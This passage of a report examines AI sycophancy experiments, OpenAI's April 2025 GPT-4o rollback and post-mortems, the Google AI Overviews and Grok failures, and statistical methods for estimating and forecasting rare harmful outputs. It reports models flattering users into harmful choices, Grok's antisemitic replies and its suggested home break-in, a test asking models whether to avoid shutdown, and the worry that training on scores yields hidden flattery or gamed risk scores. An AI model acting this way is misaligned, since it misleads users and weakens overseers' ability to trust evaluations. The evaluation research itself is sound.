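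The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the forum and read a reply that either supported or criticised what they had done. In the third, they recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with a model set up to be either sycophantic or not. Participants then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table shows how the sycophantic replies changed their average ratings.

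| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, friendly or machine-like tone (804 people) | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI (801 people) | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Participant's own conflict, live chat (800 people) | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The effects were smallest when the conflict was real, perhaps because participants could weigh the model's reply against their own memories. The ten per cent figure, about half a point on a seven-point scale, is probably the best guide of the three to real conversations. Neither a friendly tone nor the label changed these judgements. Participants trusted a reply less when they thought it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much, so a notice reminding users they are talking to a machine may do little to protect them.

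Participants also rated sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher for quality, trusted the sycophantic model more and were 13% more willing to use it again. Claude's users had also given potentially harmful conversations more thumbs up than average, but those conversations may have differed from the rest in other ways. Cheng and colleagues assigned the replies at random, so their results show that flattery itself raises ratings. An A/B test is therefore likely to favour the more flattering of two models, as happened with OpenAI's April 2025 update.

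The biggest weakness of these experiments is that none of them had a neutral reply. Reading a critical reply may have made participants more willing to apologise than they were at the start, so some of the difference may be a benefit of criticism rather than a harm of flattery. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies but found that people often took them as approval.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic model with a neutral one. A second model removed supportive language from the neutral model's replies. In a study of 1,099 people, one conversation with the sycophantic model did not make participants blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with the neutral model. The study measured different things from Cheng's, so the results do not contradict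 each other, but they suggest that part of Cheng's effect came from the critical replies, or that neutral replies work as mild approval. If neutral replies do work that way, a test that penalises only open praise will miss some of the replies that make people surer they were right.

### Three weeks of advice, and what people did afterwards

One conversation is very little exposure compared with the months that Bowen Wan and Stein-Erik Soelberg spent talking to ChatGPT, so Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week experiment with 1,364 Americans. Those assigned to a chatbot had 12 conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, and a control group had none. The conversations covered situations in which agreement could be harmful, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

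At the end, people who had used the sycophantic version were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than those who had used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They were almost as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to friends and family. They did not spend less time with other people, become less intellectually humble or feel worse overall. These effects are small, and the satisfaction measure was preregistered as exploratory, so the study should be repeated before anyone relies on its findings.

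Three weeks may also be too short, and the chatbot did not remember earlier conversations, which ChatGPT can now do. Still, the experiment provides no evidence that a few weeks of flattery will seriously harm an average adult. We can learn little from it about people who are already unwell, and much of the evidence from lawsuits and support groups is about such people.

In a separate study, 500 people tried all three versions without labels and chose the one they would most like to keep talking to. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic version, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it mostly said that it understood them best and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Letting users pick their chatbot's personality would therefore probably not solve the problem.

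What people say they will do may also differ from what they do. Cheng and colleagues came closest to measuring behaviour when they analysed letters that participants wrote to the other person in the conflict. In these letters, 75% of participants who had received critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattering ones. But writing an apology for a researcher is much easier than making one in person. The conflicts were also mild because Cheng and colleagues wanted to avoid distressing participants, as they explain in their 2025 preprint.

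Other experiments suggest that people do act on a chatbot's advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes one by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following advice about health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. That result relies on participants' own reports, whereas the Sichuan researchers could look at prescriptions. In another experiment, by Landes and colleagues, few participants adopted moral advice that came with bad reasons. This is only mildly reassuring, because flattering advice can come with reasons that sound good.

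Cheng's results suggest that flattery can also harm third parties, but nobody asked the other people in the quarrels whether they were harmed. An experiment could recruit both people in a quarrel, let one discuss it with a flattering, neutral or critical model, and ask the other person a few weeks later whether they had received an apology.

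## Developers' own accounts of failures their tests missed

In April 2025, OpenAI accidentally released a flattering model in a product that 500 million people used every week, compared with the few hundred people at a time who saw the deliberately flattering model in Cheng and colleagues' research. OpenAI then published two post-mortems, or accounts of what had gone wrong. A post-mortem can describe things outsiders never see, such as how the company trained the model and why it went ahead with the release despite doubts. The company also chooses what to leave out, so it helps to compare its account with outside evidence.

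### Five days in April

OpenAI began releasing the update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The company watched people's reactions over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that a developer places ahead of the user's messages, because it could do that quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

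Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects some replies users reported. One user told ChatGPT they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. It answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." Users chose which replies to post, so these are unlikely to be typical.

OpenAI published its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, within days and blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, called it "relatively thin". The account did not mention that OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, or that some of its testers had had doubts. The company admitted both in a longer post on 2 May.

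### A reward for being liked

Late in training, a model goes through reinforcement learning. It writes answers to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and the training software adjusts the model to make highly rated answers more likely. OpenAI combines several ratings, which it calls reward signals, for things such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. This could happen even if the primary signal itself stayed the same. Suppose the primary signal gives a candid answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, so training favours the candid answer. A new signal then gives them 4 and 9 points, and counts for half as much:

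candid answer: 8 + 0.5 × 4 = 10

flattering answer: 6 + 0.5 × 9 = 10.5

With these invented figures, training now favours flattery.

The update also included changes to the model's use of memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI thinks that together they may have tipped the model into sycophancy. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse for some users, though it had no evidence of a general effect. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, points out that memory is extremely hard to test because testers would have to invent users with realistic histories and could never cover them all.

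OpenAI's explanation is plausible and fits Cheng's finding that flattery raises ratings. But OpenAI called it an early assessment, and neither post describes retraining the model without the thumbs signal to see whether the flattery stopped. The system prompt may also have contributed. According to Georgetown Law, OpenAI model designer Aidan McLaughlin wrote on X that the update launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". OpenAI mentions the system prompt in its post-mortem only as part of the fix.

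### Why the checks passed

OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its Model Spec explicitly discouraged it. Some of its researchers were also studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on ChatGPT, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Its offline evaluations, including those of the model's behaviour, generally looked good because they were not broad or deep enough to reveal the problem.

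The safety evaluations could have blocked the launch, but OpenAI says they were "mostly focused on direct harms performed by a malicious user". Someone who has stopped taking medication is not malicious, and a reply congratulating them for it contains no dangerous instructions for these evaluations to catch. OpenAI also tested answers about health and suicide, but it has not explained what counted as a failure in those tests.

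The post-mortem does not make clear whether this update qualified for red teaming. OpenAI had expected the change to be "fairly subtle", so it may not have qualified.

The expert testers came closest to catching the sycophancy, though nobody had explicitly asked them to look for it. Some reported that the model "felt" slightly off, while others were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against good scores and a favourable A/B test and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

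Lambert estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of measurements, and he thinks researchers find it very hard to trust a gut feeling over so many numbers. But the measurements did not really conflict with the testers' judgment, because none of them measured sycophancy directly, and good scores in mathematics and coding are not evidence that a model will discourage a reckless plan.

OpenAI could have based a sycophancy test on existing work. Georgetown Law lists two public test sets, and the Model Spec practically describes a third test by requiring the facts in an answer to stay the same however the user phrases the question. A tester could ask the model whether it is safe to stop a blood pressure drug suddenly, then ask again after remarking that doctors overmedicate old people. The model would fail if the facts in its answer changed. This test might still miss praise for a bad plan, which was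 a large part of the problem in April.

### Approval as a reward and as a test

The A/B test had a more basic fault. OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn approval from users, then took their approval as evidence that the training had worked. If people rate an answer partly on how useful it is and partly on how much it flatters them, an update changes their ratings roughly as follows:

change in approval = change in usefulness + b × change in flattery

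Here b is the extra approval that each point of flattery earns. Suppose b is 0.5 and an update makes answers 2 points less useful and 10 points more flattering. Approval rises by 3 points even though the answers are worse. Testing the update on more users would measure the 3-point rise more precisely but would not reveal the 2-point loss in usefulness.

The problem gets worse when approval is also the training reward. An update trained without that reward might make a model more or less flattering by chance, but training on approval pushes the model towards flattery whenever that is an easier way to raise approval than being more useful. The model's faults are then likely to be ones that raise its test score.

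An A/B test can still catch faults that users dislike, such as rudeness or very slow replies. OpenAI's test also included side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, but these came from the same users, who might well prefer a flattering answer there too.

One remedy would be to have someone other than the prompt's writer rate the answer. Lambert quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the reply. A stranger has no stake in whether the daughter gets permission to cut her mother's dose, but doesn't know her mother either, so this would work best if raters also had the relevant facts about the patient.

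In its first account, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This would help with advice that users come to regret, but it would help less with false beliefs they never give up or with harm to third parties.

### What OpenAI promised and what it changed

OpenAI promised several changes to its release process after the rollback. Readers can check some of these changes in its system cards, the public reports that accompany new models. The most relevant are the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) and the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026).

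| Promise in spring 2025 | What the later cards show |
|---|---|
| Test for sycophancy before release | Results for GPT-5, but no separate sycophancy score in the main safety sections of the two 2026 cards |
| Treat hallucination, personality and similar problems as reasons to block a launch | Scores for several kinds of behaviour, but no stated pass marks |
| Improve A/B tests | A measure of sycophancy in live use for GPT-5, and a safety review during online tests of GPT-5.5 Instant |
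| Give more weight to hands-on testing | Little that an outsider could use to check this |
| Let some users try models early and give direct feedback | No mention in the main safety sections |
| Explain known limitations | Some weaknesses disclosed, including in health conversations |

OpenAI soon had a test for sycophancy, and in August 2025 it reported that GPT-4o had scored 0.145 on a fixed set of messages and GPT-5's fast version 0.052, where lower is better. In early live tests, the new model was sycophantic 69% less often than GPT-4o with free users and 75% less often with paying users. The live tests improved on the April test because OpenAI assessed a random sample of the model's replies instead of relying on whether users liked them.

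However, OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5, so the original fault could return in a new form. If the graders used in training and testing were similar, GPT-5 may have learned to avoid only the flattery they could detect. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, welcomes the reduction in obvious flattery but warns that such training could eventually produce flattery that people don't notice. Human raters who played no part in the training could help check for this.

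Tests for emotional reliance took longer, and OpenAI released GPT-5 without them. When it later ran its new tests on the 15 August version, 50.7% of replies were acceptable for emotional reliance and 27.3% for conversations with signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. The version released on 3 October scored 97.6% and 92.6%. OpenAI had built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the scores do not show how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use. The tests could also miss new mistakes that an updated model makes in other kinds of conversation.

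The October version also hallucinated more on a set of short factual questions, at a rate of 52%, up from 49%. This small increase may not matter, but OpenAI had promised to treat hallucination as a possible reason to block a launch. Without a stated pass mark, nobody outside the company can tell how large an increase would have been too much.

The GPT-5.4 card reports that, on a test of realistic health conversations, the model sought much less context than GPT-5.2 and was worse at asking for information that might be missing. This weakness matters for the carer's question. OpenAI kept its promise to explain limitations in this case, but it still released the model.

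The 2026 cards also include new tests with simulated users, and the GPT-5.4 card describes a trial of replaying real conversations. For GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI looked for unsafe replies in both online tests and offline evaluations. The offline score for emotional reliance fell by a statistically insignificant amount, while the online review found no increase in undesirable replies. OpenAI said it would investigate the differences between the two kinds of test.

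The same card describes a better way to use feedback from users. OpenAI collected conversations in which users had flagged a factual error and tested whether the new model also made errors in them. In April, by contrast, OpenAI had used ratings from users as a reward in training the model. The newer method still can't find errors that users don't notice.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September 2026, claims safer responses in severe cases where the danger comes from the context rather than an explicit request. Many of the harms in lawsuits and case reports arose this way. The claim, like the earlier results, comes from OpenAI itself. In July 2025, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification.

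### Google and the rocks

Google had a different sort of failure a year earlier, in May 2024. Soon after it released AI Overviews to everyone in the United States, people began sharing absurd summaries, including advice to use glue to keep cheese on a pizza. Google said in its explanation, *AI Overviews*, that it had tested the feature with red teaming, samples of typical queries and a share of live searches.

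Google mostly blamed unusual queries and poor sources. Hardly anyone had ever searched for "How many rocks should I eat?", and one of the few pages on the subject was satire that a geological software company had republished. Google also thought some people were entering nonsensical searches to provoke errors.

Most people would recognise the page about eating rocks as a joke, but Google's system did not. Google acknowledged that the system sometimes misinterpreted language on web pages. The unusual queries only partly explain this error. They better explain why the tests missed it, since a sample of typical queries would rarely include the questions that revealed the weakness. Such tests probably also miss problems with searches for small firms such as Wolf River Electric.

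Google made more than a dozen technical changes, such as limiting the use of satire and forum posts in its AI summaries. It also stopped showing summaries for some queries where they were not helpful. This is easier for a search engine than for a chatbot because the user still gets a list of links.

Google said it had found violations of its content policies on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries that produced a summary. This is reassuring about obscene or dangerous content, but a summary can be wrong without breaking those policies. Google compared the summaries' accuracy with that of another search feature, featured snippets, but gave no error rate for either. It also said that users were more satisfied with their search results, which is weak evidence of accuracy.

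### Grok's old instructions

xAI's chatbot Grok replies to people in public on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and suggested how to break into a particular user's home and assault him. Some people had provoked it, but in other cases it produced Nazi references unprompted.

xAI blamed the instructions around the model. Its statement, quoted at length in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), traces the problem to an update on the night of 7 July that brought outdated instructions back into use for 16 hours. xAI ran experiments to find which lines were responsible and identified three. They told Grok not to worry about offending "politically correct" people, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to "keep it engaging". According to xAI, these lines led Grok to repeat and reinforce the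 hate speech in a thread.

In August, xAI's head of legal affairs, Lily Lim, told lawmakers that the underlying model was unaffected and that the cause was "a bug, plain and simple", Jewish Insider reports. She also said that xAI ran "extensive evaluations" before any update to Grok. Both statements could be true if those evaluations covered the model but not the complete product with its faulty instructions. Developers therefore need to test the model and its instructions together whenever either changes.

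xAI's experiments are good evidence that the three lines mattered. They do not fully clear the model, because another model might have received the same lines and still refused to praise Hitler.

Over the preceding weekend, xAI had also updated Grok's public instructions to tell it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", according to a report by The Verge quoted in PolitiFact. The new line is close to one of the outdated lines that xAI blamed. This deliberate change may have contributed to the failure, although nobody has shown how much.

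There had also been a warning in May, when Grok questioned whether six million Jews had died in the Holocaust. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" and promised checks to prevent anyone from changing Grok's prompts without review. In the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), Senators Jacky Rosen and James Lankford and other members of Congress asked whether tests before the May and July updates had shown any signs of antisemitism, and if so, why xAI had released the updates. OpenAI had admitted, when asked a similar question, that it overruled its testers. Lim told a different group of lawmakers that xAI had added more pre-release tests.

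### Which failures companies explain

Companies have good reasons to favour explanations that point to easily fixed causes. Google could adjust its handling of odd searches, and xAI could delete a few lines. OpenAI's account is more convincing where the company admits faults, such as the missing test and the overruled testers, because these admissions could harm its reputation and help people who sue it.

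Even so, Georgetown Law's brief lists questions that OpenAI left unanswered, including who approved the update and how OpenAI informed users who had received the harmful replies. The brief also cites a Financial Times report, published two weeks before the update, that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources for safety testing. More time might have helped the expert testers work out what felt wrong, but repeating tests that did not measure sycophancy would not have helped much.

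Lambert considers the model's flattery a simple error in training and evaluation, though some people in the industry suspected that OpenAI had made the model flattering on purpose and withdrew it only because of the reaction. OpenAI deliberately rewarded approval, but this does not mean that it wanted a flattering model.

Companies are also more likely to explain failures that the public has already noticed. The replies from GPT-4o, AI Overviews and Grok were so strange that people shared them widely within days. But if an update doubled the share of carers who got bad advice about a dose, from 1% to 2%, those carers might have no reason to post a screenshot.

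## The statistics of rare failures

A developer would need only a few thousand suitable test questions to notice that bad advice to carers had doubled from 1% to 2%. Rarer failures are much harder to find, because a test of that size will probably not trigger any of them. The developer must then decide how much safety a test with no failures demonstrates.

### What a clean test shows

Suppose a developer picks n prompts at random from those that users send, collects one answer to each and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, each answer has a 1 − p chance of being safe, so the chance of n safe answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of happening:

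(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, more than 95% of such tests would produce at least one failure. A test of 300 prompts with no failures therefore gives an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate, and a test of 10,000 with no failures gives 0.03%.

Doctors have long used this rule. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who read that an operation has had no complications, or who have not yet had a disaster themselves. They say it applies to samples of more than 30.

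A test of 10,000 prompts that finds no failures cannot rule out a failure rate of 0.03%. If the 300 million people who ask ChatGPT about their health each week sent one question each, that rate would mean 90,000 bad answers a week. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero.

Now take a failure that happens once in a million prompts. The chance that 10,000 test prompts will show it at least once is about 1%:

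1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 0.01

If a model fails on one in a million prompts, testers would need to try about 3 million prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure. A billion conversations with one prompt each would contain about 1,000 of these failures. Replaying real conversations through a new model does not solve the problem either, since OpenAI says its version of this method cannot be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

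### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

Here, a prompt's elicitation probability is the chance that it produces a bad answer. A tester can learn little about it from one safe answer, but can estimate it by sampling many answers to the same prompt and calculating the fraction that are bad. Three bad answers in 1,000 would give an estimate of 0.003.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these probabilities to forecast failures that a test is too small to show. The team, mostly at Anthropic, looked at how the highest elicitation probability rises as the number of prompts grows. A probability can't go above 1, so it can't keep rising in a straight line. They therefore convert each one into a score:

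ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p but has no upper limit. Among the highest scores, the researchers expect the logarithm of the share of prompts exceeding a given score to fall in a straight line as that score rises. Extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, predicts such a line for many kinds of data, though not all. They argue for it here partly by analogy with how language models improve during training, so the accuracy of the forecasts is better evidence.

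If Q(n) is the score that one prompt in n exceeds, the line is

ln(1/n) = a × Q(n) + b

where a and b are numbers that the tester estimates from the data. This is equation 4 in the paper. Since ln(1/n) is the same as −ln n, rearranging it gives

Q(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

The formula here has ln n + b, but equation 5 in the paper has ln n − b, which does not follow from equation 4. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) uses the correct sign when it restates the method.

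To illustrate the forecast, suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 fails with probability 0.001 and the riskiest in 1,000 with probability 0.01. Between the two, −ln p falls by a third, from 6.91 to 4.61. A straight line in ψ means that −ln p falls by the same proportion, here a third, with every tenfold increase in prompts.

| Number of prompts | −ln p for the riskiest | Chance that the riskiest fails |
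|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.91 | 0.001 (measured) |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | 0.01 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 3.07 | 0.05 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 2.05 | 0.13 (forecast) |

Simply multiplying the probability by ten at each step would have given 1 at 100,000 prompts and an impossible 10 at a million.

The sign in equation 5 makes a big difference. In this example a is about −5.7 and b about −15.6, so the correct formula gives 0.13 for 100,000 prompts, while the printed one gives 0.99. The printed formula also does not reproduce the two measurements that went into it. It is probably a misprint, because Jones and colleagues' forecasts were reasonably accurate and can hardly have come from it.

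The real method fits the line to the ten highest scores in the test set instead of two points. The slope still depends on only ten prompts, so a different random test set could give a noticeably different forecast.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues mainly tested the method on misuse. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, they had a model write 100,000 prompts designed to extract information about it. They made forecasts from test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared them with the riskiest prompt among 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most of these experiments, they calculated the chance of one particular harmful sentence from the model's token probabilities instead of sampling answers repeatedly. This takes much less compute but misses answers that give the same information in other words.

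Forecasts for the riskiest prompt were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and they were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which assumed all the scores followed a bell curve, underestimated the true value more than twice as often. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

The average error was about 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Many of the probabilities were tiny, though, and the average error in the probabilities themselves was below 0.02, so the forecasts were better than these factors suggest. Increasing the test set from 100 prompts to 1,000 reduced the typical error nearly fivefold.

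In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or 500 answers to each prompt. Those forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average, and were right 75% of the time about whether the riskiest prompt would fail more often than not.

Jones and colleagues also ran one experiment in which nobody was trying to provoke the model, which makes it more relevant to the carer. They wrote 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then gave the model two-option questions on topics such as whether to avoid being shut down. Their forecast for the worst system prompt was off by 0.05 on average. The error was 0.14 when no test prompt had yet made the bad option the more likely choice, which is when a developer would need a forecast. They warn that a model may behave differently when it is not answering multiple-choice questions.

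All the models were versions of Claude 3 and Claude 3.5 from 2024, several generations behind current ones. The forecasts covered at most 1,000 times as many prompts as the tests, while going from 1,000 prompts to a billion is a millionfold increase. Jones and colleagues think the method could work at that scale, but they could not check this.

The riskiest prompt matters less for unintended harm than for misuse, because an attacker can reuse and share a prompt that produces a harmful answer, while a carer may ask a question only once. Suppose 100,000 carers each ask one question. The riskiest question has a 13% chance of getting a dangerous answer, and each of the others has a 0.01% chance. The riskiest question adds 0.13 to the expected number of dangerous answers, and the others together add about 10.

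Jones and colleagues also forecast what they call aggregate risk, the chance of at least one failure among all the answers:

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

For the 100,000 carers, the probability of at least one dangerous answer is more than 99.99%, and it would still be above 99% if the others' risk were half as high. The sum of the probabilities would be more useful to a developer, because it shows whether to expect five dangerous answers or ten.

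### Cheaper estimates and harder tests

Finding rare failures by repeated sampling takes many samples. If a prompt produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, 100 answers in a row will all be safe 99% of the time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* describes a method that needs fewer samples. It samples from a copy of the model that has been altered to be less safe, then corrects for the alteration. If the copy gives a certain harmful answer 10% of the time and the original gives it 0.01% of the time, each appearance of that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure.

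The corrected estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The method also worked for sycophancy and hallucination. For each, the researchers used 20 innocent but leading questions, because models fail on typical innocent questions so rarely that the researchers could not have checked the estimates. They tested only fairly small models. The method requires access to a model's internal workings, so a developer could use it but most outsiders could not. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes another way to get the probabilities that the forecasts need.

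Outsiders can test newer commercial models with a method from *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026). The method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. If one prompt in ten produces a long answer, one in ten of those produces a very long answer, and one in ten of those produces an enormous one, then one prompt in 1,000 produces an enormous answer. Eshra and colleagues tested the method on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and report that it needs as few as 200 evaluations. But they measured runaway length, a failure that wastes money more than it hurts people, and they used prompts generated by a mathematical procedure. They say the resulting probabilities are for comparing models and do not estimate how often something happens in real use.

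The original forecasting method gave forecasts that were too low for all eleven models when Schwarzer and Niekum tried it on real users' prompts. They took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of conversations with chatbots, and forecast the highest chance that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The models were open and mostly much smaller than commercial ones, though Schwarzer and Niekum found no trend with size. An offensive first word is also very different from bad medical advice. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that forecasts for real users will be too low only a third of the time.

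Schwarzer and Niekum suggest training models so that their worst failures are easier to forecast. In their two main experiments, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in a password-guessing game and about 14 in a simple maze with traps. They acknowledge that a model might learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer. OpenAI took a similar risk when it used a sycophancy score to train GPT-5.

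### A thousand prompts from fifty cases

The 3/n bound assumes that the test prompts are independent, meaning that failing on one doesn't change the chance of failing on another. Test writers often break this assumption by producing many versions of the same case, as Ramaswamy's team did when it drew 64 emergency responses from four case descriptions. Suppose a test has 20 versions each of 50 cases, or 1,000 prompts, and the versions of a case always pass or fail together. The test then has only 50 independent results, so if there are no failures the bound is 6%, compared with 0.3% for 1,000 independent prompts. The bound for a real test usually falls between these two figures.

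Failures tend to cluster. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports that when researchers varied the details of school arithmetic problems, a small set of inputs caused a disproportionate number of the errors. A test can easily miss such a cluster, or hit it by chance and make the model look worse than it is.

Similar prompts can also make a forecast look better than it is. In one experiment, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* successfully predicts the worst risk among unseen prompts. But the experiment used 25 rewordings of each of 309 questions, and randomly assigned 30% of these prompts to the test and 70% to checking the prediction. Almost every question used for checking had therefore also appeared in the test with different wording. The result is good evidence that a forecast can cover new wordings of the same questions, but weak evidence that it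 can cover new questions.

Independence also fails within a conversation. Bowen Wan raised concerns about her taper at least 158 times. If each reply had separately had a 1% chance of being dangerous, the chance of at least one dangerous reply would have been about 80%:

1 − 0.99^158 ≈ 0.80

Her real risk could have been higher or lower, because a model that has already endorsed a plan may be more likely to endorse it again. A failure rate for single answers isn't enough to tell which.

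A test can also lose its independence when a developer reuses it. If the developer corrects the model's answers to the prompts that failed and runs the same prompts again, finding no failures mostly shows that the corrections worked. The developer needs new prompts before using the 3/n bound.

### The carer missing from the test set

Even independent test prompts give a misleading bound if they differ from what people ask in practice. Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and real ones come from the same source, and hope that developers can approximate this with past conversations or small trial releases. Red teams choose prompts to provoke failure, so their success rate doesn't measure how often the model fails for ordinary users.

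Small changes in wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reports that when a model reworded harmful requests without trying to get round the safeguards, that chance often changed by several powers of ten. For one request, it went from 0.02% to 45% in the worst of the 25 rewordings. These were requests a model should refuse, and innocent questions may be less sensitive to wording. However, the Swiss patient's vague question also got a worse answer than his doctors' clearer one.

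A test can miss a kind of question entirely even when the developer samples real prompts at random. Suppose one health question in 5,000 is about coming off a seizure drug, and the model gives dangerous advice on these half the time. The overall failure rate is then one in 10,000. A random test of 1,000 health questions has an 82% chance of including no question about coming off a seizure drug, and in that case generating more answers to each test question would not reveal the failure.

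Extrapolation fails here too, because the line depends on which prompts happen to be in the test. If the riskiest of those are about headaches and vitamins, their scores contain little information about seizure drugs. Schwarzer and Niekum created this situation in their password game. One especially effective kind of attack made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a simulated release with 891 prompts usually contained at least one. As a result, the original model's forecasts were far too low.

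Developers can reduce this problem by testing important topics separately. If questions about changing a dose make up 1% of health questions, a random test of 10,000 health questions will include about 100 of them, and a clean result puts an upper bound of 3% on the failure rate for that topic. A clean result on 10,000 dose questions would lower the bound to 0.03%. This works only for dangers that somebody has thought of, and the list of topics needs updating as people find new uses for a model.

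### Harm the grader does not recognise

The bound also assumes that the grader notices every failure. If it catches only a share s of them, a clean test limits the rate of failures it can catch, s × p, to 3/n. The bound on the true failure rate is therefore

p ≈ 3 / (s × n)

Suppose a grader that checks only facts catches one in five harmful answers. If it flags nothing in a test of 10,000 prompts, the upper bound on the rate of harmful answers is 0.15%, five times what it would be if the grader caught every harmful answer. If the grader catches none of them, the test gives no bound, however many prompts it includes.

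Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial reports no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to summarising evidence on the harms of treatment, recommends asking how many patients the investigators studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked for harm. For example, investigators who never asked patients about their mood would not have found depression.

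Jones and colleagues could avoid much of this difficulty because they were looking for particular sentences or telltale words. The carer's case has no such word, and Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's grader missed some dangerous answers until it was given more information about the user. A grader without such information would underestimate the elicitation probability of prompts where that information matters, and the ten prompts that determine the forecast might then exclude them.

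A stricter grader would catch more harm but could raise more false alarms. If a failure happens once in a million prompts, a grader that wrongly flags one in 10,000 safe answers would raise about 100 false alarms for every real failure.

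## Red teaming: how it searches for unintended harm and what it finds

Red teamers choose questions that they expect a model to answer badly, so they can find a rare failure with far fewer prompts than a random test would need. For example, a random test of 1,000 health questions will probably include none about coming off a seizure drug, but a red team can ask about that right away. This works only if someone thinks of the failure in advance, and red teaming began as a way of thinking about enemies rather than unintended harm.

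### From war games to chatbots

Military red teams thought like the enemy to find weaknesses in their own side's plans. Computer-security teams later borrowed the idea and simulated break-ins to find flaws in a network before criminals did. In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues used 26 interviews and observations at three public events to study how AI developers adapted the practice. They point out that the older kinds of red team examine people and routines as well as technology, because accidents often result from normal practice. AI red teaming usually means prompting a finished model and seeing what it does wrong.

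Two studies from 2022 were early templates for red teaming language models. Ganguli and colleagues, at Anthropic, hired 324 crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) to provoke the company's models into harmful replies. Collecting nearly 40,000 prompts took eight months, according to Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from Britain's communications regulator. Perez and colleagues had a language model write the prompts instead, and Ofcom reports that these compared well with human ones for variety and complexity. Much automated red teaming still works this way, with one model writing prompts, the model under test answering them, and a grader, often a third model, deciding which answers are harmful.

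People in the field call such tests "adversarial", but Singh and colleagues note that some use the word only for malicious behaviour, while others use it for any test under extreme or unexpected conditions. Only the second meaning covers a test in which a tired daughter asks an honest question.

### Red teaming the carer's question

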